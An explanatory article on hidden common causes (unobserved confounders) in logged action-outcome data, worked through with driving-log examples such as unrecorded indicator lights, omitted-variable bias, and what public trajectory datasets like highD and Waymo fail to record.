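# Hidden common causes of actions and outcomes in logged data

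## Logged actions, outcomes and hidden state

A hidden common cause, or unobserved confounder, is an unrecorded variable that influences both what an agent does and what happens next. Hidden common causes make it hard to learn from records of past behaviour which actions work, because an action and an outcome can be correlated even when the action contributed nothing to the outcome. This problem affects hospital records, because doctors notice things about patients that they don't write down. It also affects the recordings of human driving that engineers use to build and test automated vehicles. For example, a driver may slow down after seeing the indicator light of the car ahead, and the recording may include the slowing down but not the light.

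### Who chose the actions

Logged data are records of states, actions and outcomes from a period in which an agent, human or machine, acted by its own rule. An entry in a driving log might hold the positions and speeds of nearby cars (the state, S), whether the driver braked hard (the action, A) and whether a collision followed (the outcome, Y). The agent is called the demonstrator. Its rule for choosing actions based on what it could perceive is the behaviour policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act so as to collect reward. Whoever learns from the log afterwards cannot go back and try a different action.

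What the demonstrator could perceive may differ from what the log contains. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) describe the order of events in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*. First, the environment produces a situation, part of which (U) is never logged. The demonstrator then picks an action, possibly in response to U. The outcome follows and may also depend on U. The learner then receives everything except U. In their driving example, an unrecorded road or weather condition affects both a driver's braking and the chance of an accident.

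If the actions in a driving log had been picked by lottery, as in a randomised trial, the entries with and without braking would contain about the same mix of wet and dry roads, and any difference in outcomes beyond chance would come from the braking. In ordinary driving logs, drivers choose when to brake, so the two groups of entries can differ before the action happens. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of a job-training programme. People with more education or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol, and more likely to find work whether they enrol or not. Comparing participants with everyone else therefore measures the combined effect of the programme, education and motivation.

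### Seeing an action and setting it

P(Y | A=a) is the distribution of the outcome among the logged entries where the action was a. P(Y | do(A=a)), written with the do-operator, is the distribution of the outcome if something outside the system set the action to a, regardless of what the demonstrator would have chosen. People mean this second distribution when they talk about the effect of an action. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) makes the same distinction, between the outcome we would see if a variable happened to equal some value and the outcome we would see if we set it to that value.

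On mornings when most commuters carry umbrellas, the pavements are usually wet by noon, but giving every commuter an umbrella on a clear morning would not make the pavements wet.

The first probability is fine as a forecast, since someone who looks out of the window and sees umbrellas has good reason to expect rain. But it is a mistake to read the forecast as advice. People make this mistake with a naive regression when they use it to estimate the outcome given the action and the recorded state, then treat the estimate as the effect of the action.

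The tools for distinguishing the two developed over most of a century. According to Wang and colleagues, Sewall Wright was using path diagrams in 1921, Jerzy Neyman defined effects for randomised experiments in 1923, and Trygve Haavelmo published his structural equations in 1943. Donald Rubin extended Neyman's framework to non-experimental records in 1974, and in 1986 James Robins extended it to actions that unfold over time. Judea Pearl introduced the do notation.

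### Structural causal models

To say what "setting" an action means, one needs a description of how the action normally comes about. A structural causal model supplies it. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define it by four ingredients: background variables that nobody observes, observed variables, a function that determines each observed variable from its inputs, and a probability distribution over the background variables. With one action, one outcome and one background variable, the model is

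$$A = f_A(U), \qquad Y = f_Y(A, U), \qquad U \sim P(U).$$

The function f_A is the behaviour policy, and f_Y describes how the world responds. The operation do(A=a) replaces the equation for A with A = a and leaves f_Y and P(U) unchanged. The assumption that they stay unchanged can fail. Wang and colleagues describe a treatment whose administration changes how the patient behaves, so the old f_Y no longer applies.

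Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which the worse treatment looks better in the logged data. Let U be a patient's age, rescaled so that patients are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The physician gives treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients (U of 0.8 or more) and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient on treatment 0 recovers if U is below 0.4. On treatment 1 the threshold is lower by some amount Δ, so treatment 1 is worse. With Δ = 0.1, 40% of patients would recover if the hospital gave everyone treatment 0, and 30% would recover if it gave everyone treatment 1. In the log, the patients on treatment 1 all have U below 0.8, and 0.3/0.8 of them recover, which is 37.5%. Nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because they are all too old. An analyst who has the treatments and recoveries but not the ages would confidently pick the worse treatment, and a larger sample would increase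 that confidence.

### Causal diagrams and back-door paths

A causal diagram represents such a model without its formulas. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first is an input to the function for the second. The basic diagram for a hidden common cause has three arrows: U → A, U → Y and A → Y. When U is unrecorded, many authors replace it and its two arrows with a dashed two-headed arrow between A and Y. Leaving out an arrow assumes that there is no direct influence, whereas including one only allows for an influence, which may be zero.

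A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Two paths connect the action and the outcome here. The first, A → Y, is the effect we want to estimate. The second, A ← U → Y, is called a back-door path because it starts with an arrow pointing into the action. Both paths contribute to the association between A and Y, so P(Y | A=a) mixes the effect of A with the association due to U. Setting the action from outside, for example by lottery, removes every arrow into A, so only the effect remains.

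Without a lottery, an analyst can still block the back-door path through U by comparing only entries that share the same value of U, provided the log contains U. Pearl's back-door criterion generalises this by stating that a set of recorded variables is enough if it blocks every back-door path and includes nothing that the action influences. The second condition is easy to violate with driving data. For example, holding fixed the car's speed two seconds after the braking removes much of the effect of braking. *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (2012) points out that the criterion is sufficient but not necessary, since some sets that fail it still give the right answer.

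### The adjustment formula

For the three-arrow diagram, the effect of the action is

$$P(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_u P(y \mid a, u)\, P(u).$$

This is the adjustment formula. In words: find how often the outcome follows action a for each value of U, then average over the values of U in the proportions in which they occur in the whole population. The log, by the ordinary rules of probability, gives

$$P(y \mid a) = \sum_u P(y \mid a, u)\, P(u \mid a).$$

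Liao and colleagues set the same pair side by side. The term P(y | a,u) is identical in both, so the way the world responds to the action is not where the trouble lies. Only the weights differ. Subtracting one line from the other leaves

$$P(y \mid do(a)) - P(y \mid a) = \sum_u P(y \mid a, u)\,\bigl[P(u) - P(u \mid a)\bigr],$$

and the whole error is the difference between P(u), how common each hidden condition is, and P(u | a), how common it is among the occasions when the demonstrator chose a.

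Suppose that, in the road-condition case, 20% of approaches to a junction are slippery. The driver can feel whether the road is slippery, but the log doesn't record it. The driver brakes hard on 60% of slippery approaches and 10% of dry ones, and hard braking halves the risk of a collision on either surface.

| | Collisions on slippery road | Collisions on dry road | Slippery share of these log entries | Collisions in the log | Collisions if set from outside |
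|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes hard | 10% | 1% | 60% | 6.4% | 2.8% |
| Does not | 20% | 2% | 10% | 3.8% | 5.6% |

In the log, the collision rate is 6.4% with hard braking and 3.8% otherwise, but hard braking actually reduces the rate from 5.6% to 2.8%. The two right-hand columns use the same collision rates for each surface but weight the surfaces differently. The second-to-last column weights them by how often the driver made each choice on each surface, which gives 60 to 40 for hard braking and 10 to 90 otherwise. The last column weights them 20 to 80 in both rows, matching the mix of surfaces on the road.

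The formula also shows that omitting U causes an error only if U has arrows to both the action and the outcome. If the demonstrator's choice is independent of U, then P(u | a) equals P(u) and the bracket is zero. If U makes no difference to the outcome once the action is fixed, then P(y | a,u) is the same for every u and the bracketed differences sum to zero.

Recording U does not always fully solve the problem either. The formula requires some entries for every combination of action and hidden condition that it averages over, a requirement statisticians call positivity. The physician in the earlier example never gave treatment 0 to anyone with U below 0.8, so even a log that recorded every patient's age would contain no data on how younger patients fare on treatment 0. An analyst would have to supply that information from outside the log.

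### The assumption behind ordinary learning from logs

Real logs record a good deal about the situation, and analysts condition on it by comparing actions within each recorded state s. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the effect of an action on average reward weights the hidden conditions u by P(u | s), while the logged average weights them by P(u | s,a). Recording more in the state S helps to the extent that it brings these two distributions closer together. If S includes the temperature and rainfall, for example, a driver's braking adds less information about the road surface.

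Ordinary methods for learning from logs assume that the gap has closed completely: once S is known, no hidden common cause of action and outcome remains. The usual name is "no unmeasured confounding". Bareinboim and colleagues state it as two conditions on the behaviour policy. Every variable in the model that fed into the action must appear in the recorded history of states and earlier actions. Whatever else moved the action must be noise that is independent of the noise behind every other variable. A driver whose foot is a little unsteady satisfies the second condition, and a driver who reacts to an unrecorded patch of ice does not. When both conditions hold,

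$$P(y \mid s, do(a)) = P(y \mid s, a),$$

and a regression on a large enough log gives the effect of the action, at least for actions that the demonstrator sometimes took in that state. Two standard ways of judging a new policy from old data depend on this equality. One reweights each logged outcome by how much more or less often the new policy would have taken the logged action. The other works backwards from the final step, estimating the value of each action in each state.

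Reinforcement learning tends to assume implicitly that there are no unobserved confounders. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) notes that a log is enough to identify the transitions and rewards under this assumption, but that the assumption is fragile in practice because the demonstrator's and learner's sensors may differ. For example, a human driver may notice things that a roof-mounted camera does not record.

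The assumption cannot be tested by checking whether, in the log, the future depends on the past only through the current state and action. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any environment with hidden common causes of this kind, there is another with the same logged transition probabilities and average rewards in which the actions have different effects. They also construct an inventory problem that passes the check both in the log and when the order is set from outside, even though unrecorded operating errors influence both the manager's ordering and the day's profit. In the log, the average profit is 0.1 for every combination of stock level and order, as if ordering made no difference. When the order is set from outside, one choice at each stock level earns 0.82 on average and the other earns 0.18.

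## How an unrecorded indicator light misleads a regression

### The highway example

The indicator-light case comes from Etesami and Geiger's *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (2020). Developers of self-driving cars had begun to film highway traffic with drones, and Etesami and Geiger asked what could go wrong when an engineer learns from such footage. In their example, one car is in the fast lane, and the driver of a lead car ahead of it in the slower lane wants to move over. The lead driver switches on the indicator, the driver behind sees it and slows down, and the lead car changes lane. The drone records how both cars move but not the indicator light.

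Etesami and Geiger simplify by assuming that when the light is on, the car behind slows and the lead car then moves over, and when it is off, neither happens. In the log, a lane change therefore follows every slowing and never happens without one, so a naive regression gives a lane-change probability of 1 when the car behind slows and 0 when it doesn't.

Someone who read those two numbers as causal effects would conclude that lead cars adapt to the car behind. It would then seem safe for an automated car in the follower's place to accelerate whenever convenient, since lead cars apparently pull out only in front of cars that slow. But the lead driver has already decided to move over, so the automated car would be speeding up into the space the lead car is about to enter.

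In the causal diagram, U is the light, A is the follower's slowing and Y is the lane change. The whole association between A and Y comes from the back-door path A ← U → Y. Better sensors on the automated car would not fix the regression, because the light is missing from the footage used to fit it. Etesami and Geiger give this case as an illustration and did not measure it. They left indicator lights out of their experiment on highway recordings because they had no ground-truth record of the lights.

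The perfect light is also the most extreme case of the difference between observing an action and setting it. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof for a model with this structure, in which a hidden variable is 1 with probability p and both recorded variables copy it. The outcome is certain among entries with A = 1, but if something outside the system sets A to 1, the outcome still has probability p. If lead drivers signal in 30% of encounters, the log shows a lane change after every slowing, but if followers were forced to slow, lead drivers would still change lanes only 30% of the time.

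When the light is perfect, positivity fails, as it did for the physician's younger patients, because the log contains no encounter in which the light was on and the follower kept going. A noisier light avoids this problem.

### A noisy version with numbers

Real signalling is much less consistent than in the example. Jokhio, Olleja and colleagues examined 1,791 lane changes by 103 drivers on highways around Gothenburg, Sweden, in *Exploring turn signal usage patterns in lane changes* (2024). The drivers signalled before starting to move over in 60% of cases, only after starting in 33%, and not at all in 7%.

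Suppose the light is on in 30% of encounters. The follower slows in 90% of encounters with the light on and in 10% of those with it off. The lead car changes lane in 80% of encounters with the light on and in 5% of those with it off, whether or not the follower slows, so slowing has no effect on lane changes in this model. The expected counts for 2,000 encounters are as follows.

| | Follower slows | Lane changes among these | Follower doesn't slow | Lane changes among these |
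|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on (600) | 540 | 432 | 60 | 48 |
| Light off (1,400) | 140 | 7 | 1,260 | 63 |
| Log without the light | 680 | 439 | 1,320 | 111 |

In each of the first two rows, the lane-change rate is the same whether or not the follower slows. The drone's log contains only the bottom row, in which the lead car changes lane in 439 of the 680 encounters where the follower slows (64.6%) and in 111 of the 1,320 where it doesn't (8.4%).

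If a controller in the following car decided at random whether to slow, the light would be on in 30% of encounters whether or not the car slowed. The lane-change rate would then be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 27.5% in both cases. The rates in the log differ by 56 percentage points because the light was on in 79.4% of the encounters where the follower slowed (540 of 680) but in only 4.5% of the others (60 of 1,320).

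### The omitted-variable formula

For regressions, there is a standard formula for the size of this error, which econometricians call omitted-variable bias. Suppose that the outcome depends on the action and the hidden common cause in a straight-line way,

$$Y = \alpha + \beta A + \gamma U + \varepsilon,$$

where β is the effect of the action, γ is the effect of the hidden cause, and ε is noise unrelated to either. Now fit a line that predicts the hidden cause from the action. This is only possible on paper, since the log lacks U:

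$$U = \delta_0 + \delta A + r.$$

A least-squares fit always leaves a remainder r that is uncorrelated with A. Substituting this line into the equation for Y gives

$$Y = (\alpha + \gamma\delta_0) + (\beta + \gamma\delta)\,A + (\gamma r + \varepsilon).$$

The last bracket is uncorrelated with A, so the slope from regressing Y on A alone converges to β + γδ as the amount of data grows. The bias is γδ, the effect of U on Y times the slope of U on A.

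*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that when the action has only two values, this slope is the difference between the two groups' averages of the hidden variable. In the highway model, γ = 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 and δ = 0.794 − 0.045 = 0.749. Their product is 0.56, the whole difference between 64.6% and 8.4%, as expected when β is zero.

The slope δ measures how well one could guess the light from the slowing, which depends on how followers behave. It is not the effect of slowing on the light, because slowing doesn't switch on anyone's indicator. If followers slowed for only half of the lit indicators instead of 90%, δ would fall to 0.49 and the difference in the log would shrink from 56 percentage points to 37, although lead drivers behaved as before. If followers ignored indicators altogether, the difference would vanish. An engineer comparing logs from two cities could easily conclude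 that lead drivers respond differently to followers, when in fact the followers differ in how often they slow for indicators.

If the regression also includes the recorded state S, the same formula holds, but δ is now the difference in U that remains after adjusting for S.

### The sign of the bias

Analysts seldom know γ or δ, but they often have a good idea of their signs. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) notes that researchers commonly "sign the bias" informally in this way. If the hidden cause makes the action and the outcome both more likely, or both less likely, the product of γ and δ is positive and the regression's slope is too high. If it makes one more likely and the other less likely, the slope is too low.

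The bias exaggerates a real effect when the two have the same sign. On the highway, when the lead car's indicator is lit, the driver behind is more likely to slow and the lead driver is more likely to change lanes, so the bias is positive. If slowing also encourages lead drivers to pull out, the regression overestimates that effect.

The same light can hide the effect of slowing on a different outcome, the distance between the two cars a few seconds later. Suppose that slowing adds 15 metres to this distance and that a lit indicator subtracts 20, because the lead car tends to squeeze in ahead. The bias is then −20 × 0.749, or about −15 metres, so the average distance in the log is about the same for followers who slowed and followers who didn't. If the light subtracted 30 metres instead, followers who slowed would end up 7.5 metres closer on average than the others, and slowing would seem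 to shorten the distance. The slippery junction in the previous section was a reversal of this kind, since drivers braked hardest where collisions were most likely anyway.

This reasoning assumes a single hidden cause, or several that push in the same direction. A driver who is late for work may both refuse to slow and provoke lead drivers into staying put, while fog may have a different effect. When the products for several causes have different signs, the signs alone don't determine the sign of their sum. The formula also assumes that the action has the same effect, β, whether the light is on or off. If slowing matters more when the light is on, the weights in the adjustment formula still give the right answer, but a single γδ does not.

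### Two models with the same log

A larger log would not reveal the error, because a model in which the light plays no part would fit it just as well. In this reaction model, followers slow at random in 34% of encounters. Lead drivers watch their mirrors and pull out 64.6% of the time if the car behind slows and 8.4% of the time if it doesn't. This model and the one above, in which the light accounts for both drivers' behavior, produce the following log.

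| | Follower slows | Follower doesn't slow |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 21.95% | 5.55% |
| No lane change | 12.05% | 60.45% |

A log of a million encounters would let us estimate each of these four percentages to within about a tenth of a percentage point. It would not help us tell the two models apart, because any particular log is exactly as probable under one as under the other. Yet making every follower slow down would leave the lane-change rate at 27.5% in the light model and raise it to 64.6% in the reaction model.

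Any method of analysis must give the same answer in both worlds, since it receives the same data. The true effect is zero in one world and 56 percentage points in the other, so any answer is wrong by at least 28 points in at least one of them. The effect of slowing is therefore not identifiable from P(A, Y), the distribution of the log, which means that even unlimited data from the log would not determine it.

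A more powerful model does not help either. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, studied structural causal models in which a neural network computes each variable from its inputs. They proved that for any structural causal model whose recorded variables take finitely many values, some model of this neural kind reproduces it completely, including the effects of actions. They also proved that training such a model to match the log almost never guarantees that it matches those effects. The exceptions have "measure zero", in roughly the sense that a dart thrown at a board has no chance of landing on one exact point. A network large enough to represent the light model can also represent the reaction model, and the training data do not favor either one.

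Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) describe the same limit in general terms in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*. With a hidden common cause like this and no further structure to rely on, neither more data nor a more expressive model will generally recover the effect. Telling the two models apart requires information from outside the log. If the drone could see indicators, for instance, its data would distinguish them, because in the light model slowing would make no difference among encounters with the light on.

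### Why the regression predicts well until an agent acts

Slowing helps to forecast lane changes, much as umbrellas help to forecast rain, as long as human drivers control the following cars. On the highway model's own log, forecasting a 64.6% chance of a lane change after a slowing and 8.4% otherwise gives a mean squared error of 0.129. Forecasting 27.5% every time gives an error of 0.199, even though it is the correct answer to the question about effects. Anyone choosing between the two on held-out data would choose the regression, which is the right choice for forecasting.

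Now let an automated car take the follower's place and, unable to see the light, never slow. The regression forecasts lane changes in 8.4% of its encounters. They happen in 27.5%, more than three times as often, and the mean squared error rises to 0.236, worse than the constant forecast. Lead drivers haven't changed. The rule linking the light to the slowing has gone, so the absence of slowing no longer means that the light is probably off. If the automated car saw indicators and slowed just as human drivers do, the regression would stay accurate, but nobody needs to estimate the effects of actions in order to go on doing what the demonstrator did. (Copying the demonstrator without seeing the light fails in its own way.)

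Rezende and colleagues illustrate how such a model affects planning with an agent that visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. An experienced agent hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies, and a model then learns to predict the reward from the sequence of actions, with no record of which bear appeared. The model predicts a reward close to 1 for going to the forest and hugging, but an agent that commits to hugging in advance earns 0.25 on average. Given the option of staying at home for a reward of 0.6, an agent that plans with this model goes to the forest, where even a perfect policy earns only 0.5 on average.

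The agent whose behaviour filled the log can see the bear. The bear becomes a hidden common cause only because the model leaves it out. Rezende and colleagues generalise this to any information that the policy used and the model lacks, all of which confounds the model. A designer can therefore introduce confounding by simplifying a model, even when the log is complete.

The same distinction arises in motion forecasting for automated vehicles. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) wanted a model that could answer questions of the form "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" They used logs equivalent to 18 years of continuous driving, giving the model the path one vehicle took and training it to predict the path of another. The extra input improved forecasting, reducing the average position error by about 10%.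 But drivers chose the logged paths in response to the traffic around them, whereas the question about action X concerns a path chosen by a planner.

In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) showed that conditioning on an action can give very different predictions from forcing it. They simulated a human-driven car and a robot car, each 15 metres from a crossing point, travelling at 8 and 5 metres per second respectively. The robot car planned to accelerate hard and go first. In 10,000 trials, they conditioned on the robot's path as if they had found it in a log of human driving, and the human driver always yielded and the cars never collided. In another 10,000 trials, they forced the robot to follow that path, and the human driver sometimes did not yield and braked much later when they did.

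The cause here differs slightly from an unrecorded light. The data include both cars' movements, but a driver's later movements are partly reactions to what the other car did a moment earlier. A car in the robot's position mostly pushes ahead when the other is already giving way, so conditioning on the whole aggressive path selects the occasions when the other driver gave way. Tang and colleagues argue that the conditional forecast in effect treats the human driver as if the robot had announced its plan in advance.

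They also explain why ordinary testing won't catch the mistake. The test log, like the training log, comes from drivers who reacted to one another, so a conditional model will always beat an interventional one when judged only by accuracy on that log. Using real urban driving data, they tested an existing forecasting model with and without the channel through which the robot's later movements could influence the forecast of the other car's earlier ones. With the channel, the model's likelihood score was 13.4% better than that of a version given no robot path at all. Removing the channel hardly changed the errors in predicted position but cut that advantage to 4.8%, so a benchmark that ranked models by likelihood would have favored keeping it.

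Some falsely safe forecasts have a different cause. Driving world models generate video of what would follow a candidate manoeuvre. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports that two leading models, given footage from just before real accidents, often generated a future without the collision. It attributes this to selection in the training data, where nearly all recordings end safely because crashes are rare and drivers usually resolve conflicts in time. *ReSim* (2025) reports that world models trained only on expert drivers' logs also produce unrealistically safe results when given actions that experts don't take, and it addresses this by adding non-expert driving from a simulator.

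The highway model has neither shortage. In two thirds of its log the follower didn't slow, and the log contains the right number of lane changes after followers kept going. Adding accident videos would help a world model trained on too few crashes, but if the added footage also lacked the indicator lights, the back-door path would remain open.

### Lead drivers who do react

One objection to the highway model is that real lead drivers look in their mirrors. Few people pull out in front of a car that is visibly accelerating towards them, so slowing surely has some effect on lane changes, and a regression that finds such an effect may be mostly right.

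There is good evidence for the premise. Jokhio, Dürr and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of surrounding traffic on lane change dynamics*, seated 29 people in a mock-up car and showed them videos of a German highway with two lanes in each direction. The participant's car was travelling at 130 km/h in the right-hand lane and closing on a slower vehicle. Its indicator came on automatically, and a car behind in the left-hand lane then accelerated, braked or held its speed. Participants pressed a button to choose whether to change lane. The behaviour of the car behind influenced these decisions more than the car ahead in the target lane did, and participants decided faster when the car behind braked.

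The researchers chose what the car behind did in each trial, rather than leaving it to a driver responding to the situation, and the indicator was always on. The experiment therefore measures the effect of A on Y with U held at "on", which can't be estimated from the drone's log. It is still a laboratory measurement. The videos stopped before any lane change began, and pressing a button in a stationary car carries no risk.

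*Analysis of Time-to-Lane-Change-Initiation Using Realistic Driving Data* (Jokhio, Olleja and colleagues, 2024) found that how long Gothenburg drivers waited between signalling and moving over depended on whether there was a car behind in the target lane and how large the gap to it was.

So the log mixes a true effect with a spurious one. To see whether a regression gives even a rough idea of the mixture, suppose that lead drivers who have signalled still pull out 80% of the time when the follower slows, but less often when the follower doesn't, with everything else in the highway model unchanged. The table shows what happens as lead drivers become more cautious.

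| Signalling lead drivers who pull out when the follower doesn't slow | Log: slows | Log: doesn't slow | Difference in the log | Lane changes if no follower ever slowed | True effect of slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.6% | 8.4% | 56 points | 27.5% | 0 points |
| 60% | 64.6% | 7.5% | 57 points | 21.5% | 6 points |
| 30% | 64.6% | 6.1% | 58 points | 12.5% | 15 points |
| 0% | 64.6% | 4.8% | 60 points | 3.5% | 24 points |

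The true effect ranges from zero to 24 points, but the difference in the log varies by less than 4. Even if the objection is entirely correct, a regression still overstates the effect by a factor of at least two and a half, and its estimate barely changes with whether lead drivers are reckless or careful.

The light in this model is more informative than real indicators seem to be. In the model, 87% of lane changes follow a signal, against the 60% that Jokhio and colleagues counted on the road. The model matches the 60% figure if the lane-change rate is 55% with the light on and 15.7% with it off, which keeps the overall rate at 27.5%. If slowing has no effect, the log then shows lane changes in 46.9% of encounters with slowing and 17.5% without. The spurious difference falls by about half, to 29 points. This may understate the bias, however, because followers can also respond to other cues,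 such as a car drifting towards the lane marking, and a log may miss some of those too.

If a follower slows first for an unrelated reason, and the lead driver notices the gap and then signals, the light is a consequence of the slowing. That part of the association is a real effect, and comparing only encounters with the same light would remove it. If the log doesn't record indicators, an analyst can't tell these encounters from the ones in which the signal came first.

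For an engineer deciding whether an automated car may keep its speed, the most important column is the lane-change rate if no follower ever slowed. The naive estimate from the log is between 5% and 8% in every row. The true rate is 27.5% in the top row and 3.5% in the bottom row, where the naive estimate is slightly too cautious. The rows differ only in what happened in the 3% of encounters where the light was on and the follower kept going, and in the drone's log those encounters look the same as all the others without slowing.

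## What driving recordings leave out

The drone footage in Etesami and Geiger's example closely resembles highD, a public set of recordings of German motorways. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (*The highD Dataset*, 2018) hovered a drone beside motorways near Cologne in 2017 and 2018 and filmed about 420 metres of road at each of six sites. Their 16.5 hours of video contain about 110,000 vehicles and 5,600 complete lane changes. Each vehicle is in view for a median of 13.6 seconds.

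Every recording comes with an aerial picture and three tables. The first gives the lanes, traffic signs and speed limits. The second gives each vehicle's size, type, direction and mean speed. The third gives each vehicle's speed, acceleration, lane position and surrounding vehicles in every frame. None of the tables has a column for brake lights or indicators.

The camera recorded 25 frames per second, fast enough to catch a blinking light, but it was badly placed to see one. Each pixel covers about 10 by 10 centimetres of road, so an indicator lamp would fill one or two pixels at best. The researchers also positioned the drone to film as little as possible of the vehicles' sides. This helps them measure positions, with an average error of less than 3 centimetres, but it hides lamps on the front and back.

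Krajewski and colleagues selected 850 lane changes in which a vehicle pulled in from the right ahead of another, and analysed them as if the vehicle behind were automated. Each is an instance of the highway example in the previous section. If these drivers signalled as often as the ones in Gothenburg, about 510 of them had an indicator on before they moved, but the data don't show which.

### Other recordings from above

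NGSIM is the older standard dataset, filmed from tall buildings by the US Department of Transportation in 2005 and 2006. Krajewski and colleagues count 90 minutes of traffic and 9,206 vehicles at its two freeway sites, with tracking errors that make some vehicles appear to collide. The copy on the data-sharing site Baselight has 25 columns, including position, size, speed, acceleration, lane, neighbouring vehicles, and origin and destination zones, but none for lights. Separate files supply some context. The Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007) includes weather data, and its *Lankershim Boulevard Dataset* (2007), from a city street, includes signal timings.

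Moers, Vater and colleagues, in *The exiD Dataset*, used a drone to record traffic at motorway entrances and exits, where drivers have more to negotiate. Gloudemans, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *I-24MOTION* that exiD covers 16.1 hours and 69,172 vehicles. The loading code in Tactics2D's *exiD (LevelX)* guide reads each vehicle's position, heading, speed and lane, but not its lights. Gloudemans and colleagues' own system uses 276 cameras on poles along 6.75 kilometres of freeway in Tennessee. It mainly produces vehicle positions, along with sizes and types.

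Newer projects have mostly used better cameras to cover more road. In *The Swarm Intelligence Freeway-Urban Trajectories (SWIFTraj) Dataset*, Han, Ji and colleagues (2026) used 16 drones to follow vehicles for up to 4.5 kilometres through Nanjing. Each drone's 5.4K camera covered about 600 by 340 metres, so each pixel covered about 11 centimetres, no finer than in highD. According to Open Net Zero, a pixel covers 30 centimetres in one recording from the Third Generation Simulation programme, a successor to NGSIM. The columns listed on Hugging Face for the drone data in *DRIFT open dataset* (2025) describe a box around each vehicle, but again not its lights.

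Even traffic lights are hard to film from the air. For *FLUID*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) flew a drone at 100 to 120 metres over three junctions in Xuancheng, China, and needed two people on the ground to film the lights. They also labelled drivers' intentions, which they say earlier drone datasets of junctions rarely did. But their examples of intentions are turns and traffic violations, which are things a driver does.

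One dataset of roundabout traffic does have a column called "signaling", with the possible values none, low, medium and high. Users on the forum of the competition site Zindi disagree about whether the column measures the use of turn indicators or any lights visible in the video, including headlights.

### The road outside the picture

The recordings also leave out things outside the frame that drivers know about. highD's filming sites have no ramps, and its publishers don't disclose exactly where the sites are. Wang and Gao (2025), in *Lane Change Inconsistencies in the highD Dataset*, examined 10,127 lane changes at the site with the most recordings, comparing drivers' speed just before a lane change with their speed five seconds after it. On average, drivers sped up by 0.50 metres per second in one direction of travel and slowed by 0.39 in the other.

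Wang and Gao suspect that an exit lies just beyond the frame in the second direction. A driver who plans to leave the motorway moves to the right and slows down, so that plan would be a hidden common cause of the lane change and the lower speed. In the first direction, they suspect that an entrance lies just upstream and that drivers who have recently joined are spreading out and speeding up.

An obvious objection is that the right-hand lanes are slower anyway. Wang and Gao report separate averages for moves to the left, and from these and the sample sizes one can calculate the averages for moves to the right.

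| Average change in speed after five seconds | Moves to the left | Moves to the right |
|---|---|---|
| First direction | +0.81 m/s | +0.23 m/s |
| Second direction | −0.01 m/s | −0.68 m/s |

Slower right-hand lanes can't explain why the same kind of move has such different outcomes in the two directions. Drivers heading for an exit don't fully explain the table either, because they should mainly affect the right-hand column, but both columns differ between directions by a similar amount, 0.8 to 0.9 metres per second. Perhaps all the traffic was slowing in one direction and speeding up in the other because of something further along the road, but an analyst with only highD can't check this.

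### Traffic signals in on-board data

A camera on a car can see traffic lights that a drone misses, but it misses some too. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains more than 530,000 nine-second scenes from Waymo's self-driving cars in six American cities, including the movements of nearby road users, a map and the states of traffic signals. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that 71.7% of the signal states were missing or unknown.

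Driving recordings omit many traffic-light states, mainly because a car's cameras capture only the lights that face its own approach. At a four-way junction, that leaves about three quarters of the signals unrecorded. Some of the recorded states are also wrong because image-recognition software misread them. In the original data, 15.7% of the scenes at signalised junctions contain a vehicle that seems to run a red light, which Yan and colleagues consider far too many to be real.

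The log is most likely to include the signal facing the Waymo car itself. *Interaction Dataset of Autonomous Vehicles with Traffic Lights and Signs* (2025) extracts more than 37,000 encounters between automated vehicles and traffic lights from the same Waymo data. Questions about other drivers are harder to answer because their signals are more likely to be missing. Suppose a driver on a side street stops and a driver on the main road goes through, because the signal controller has shown the first a red light and the second a green one. If the log omits those signals, a naive regression makes it look as though the second driver went because the first one stopped.

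### Labelling lights from video

One remedy is to label vehicles' lights in video. *TLD* (Chai, Mu and Xu, 2024) does this for 17.78 hours of driving footage, mostly from YouTube, with the rest from an earlier research dataset filmed in Tokyo. People labelled 152,690 frames containing 307,509 views of vehicles. In the YouTube part, each vehicle has one label for its brake lights and another for its indicators, which can be off, left, right, both or unknown. Many earlier datasets had a single label per vehicle, so they could record only one of the two when a car was braking and signalling at once.

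Sunlight on a red lamp cover can make the lamp look lit, and at night the side lights sit close to the brake lights. A flashing indicator is also dark half the time, so a program that looks at single frames reports it as going on and off. Chai and colleagues therefore added a rule about duration. With their example settings, an indicator counts as on once it has been lit for 0.1 seconds, and as off only after it has been dark for 0.6 seconds.

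The best classifier Chai and colleagues tested scored 96.8 out of 100 for brake lights and 86.8 for indicators on F1, a measure that penalises both missed lights and false alarms. Plain accuracy would be misleading because the indicators are off in 95% of the test images, so a network that labelled every indicator "off" was right 95% of the time. The best classifier still missed 18% of left and right signals in single images. The scores may also be too high, since the images were split at random and nearly identical pictures of one car could end up in both the training set and the test set.

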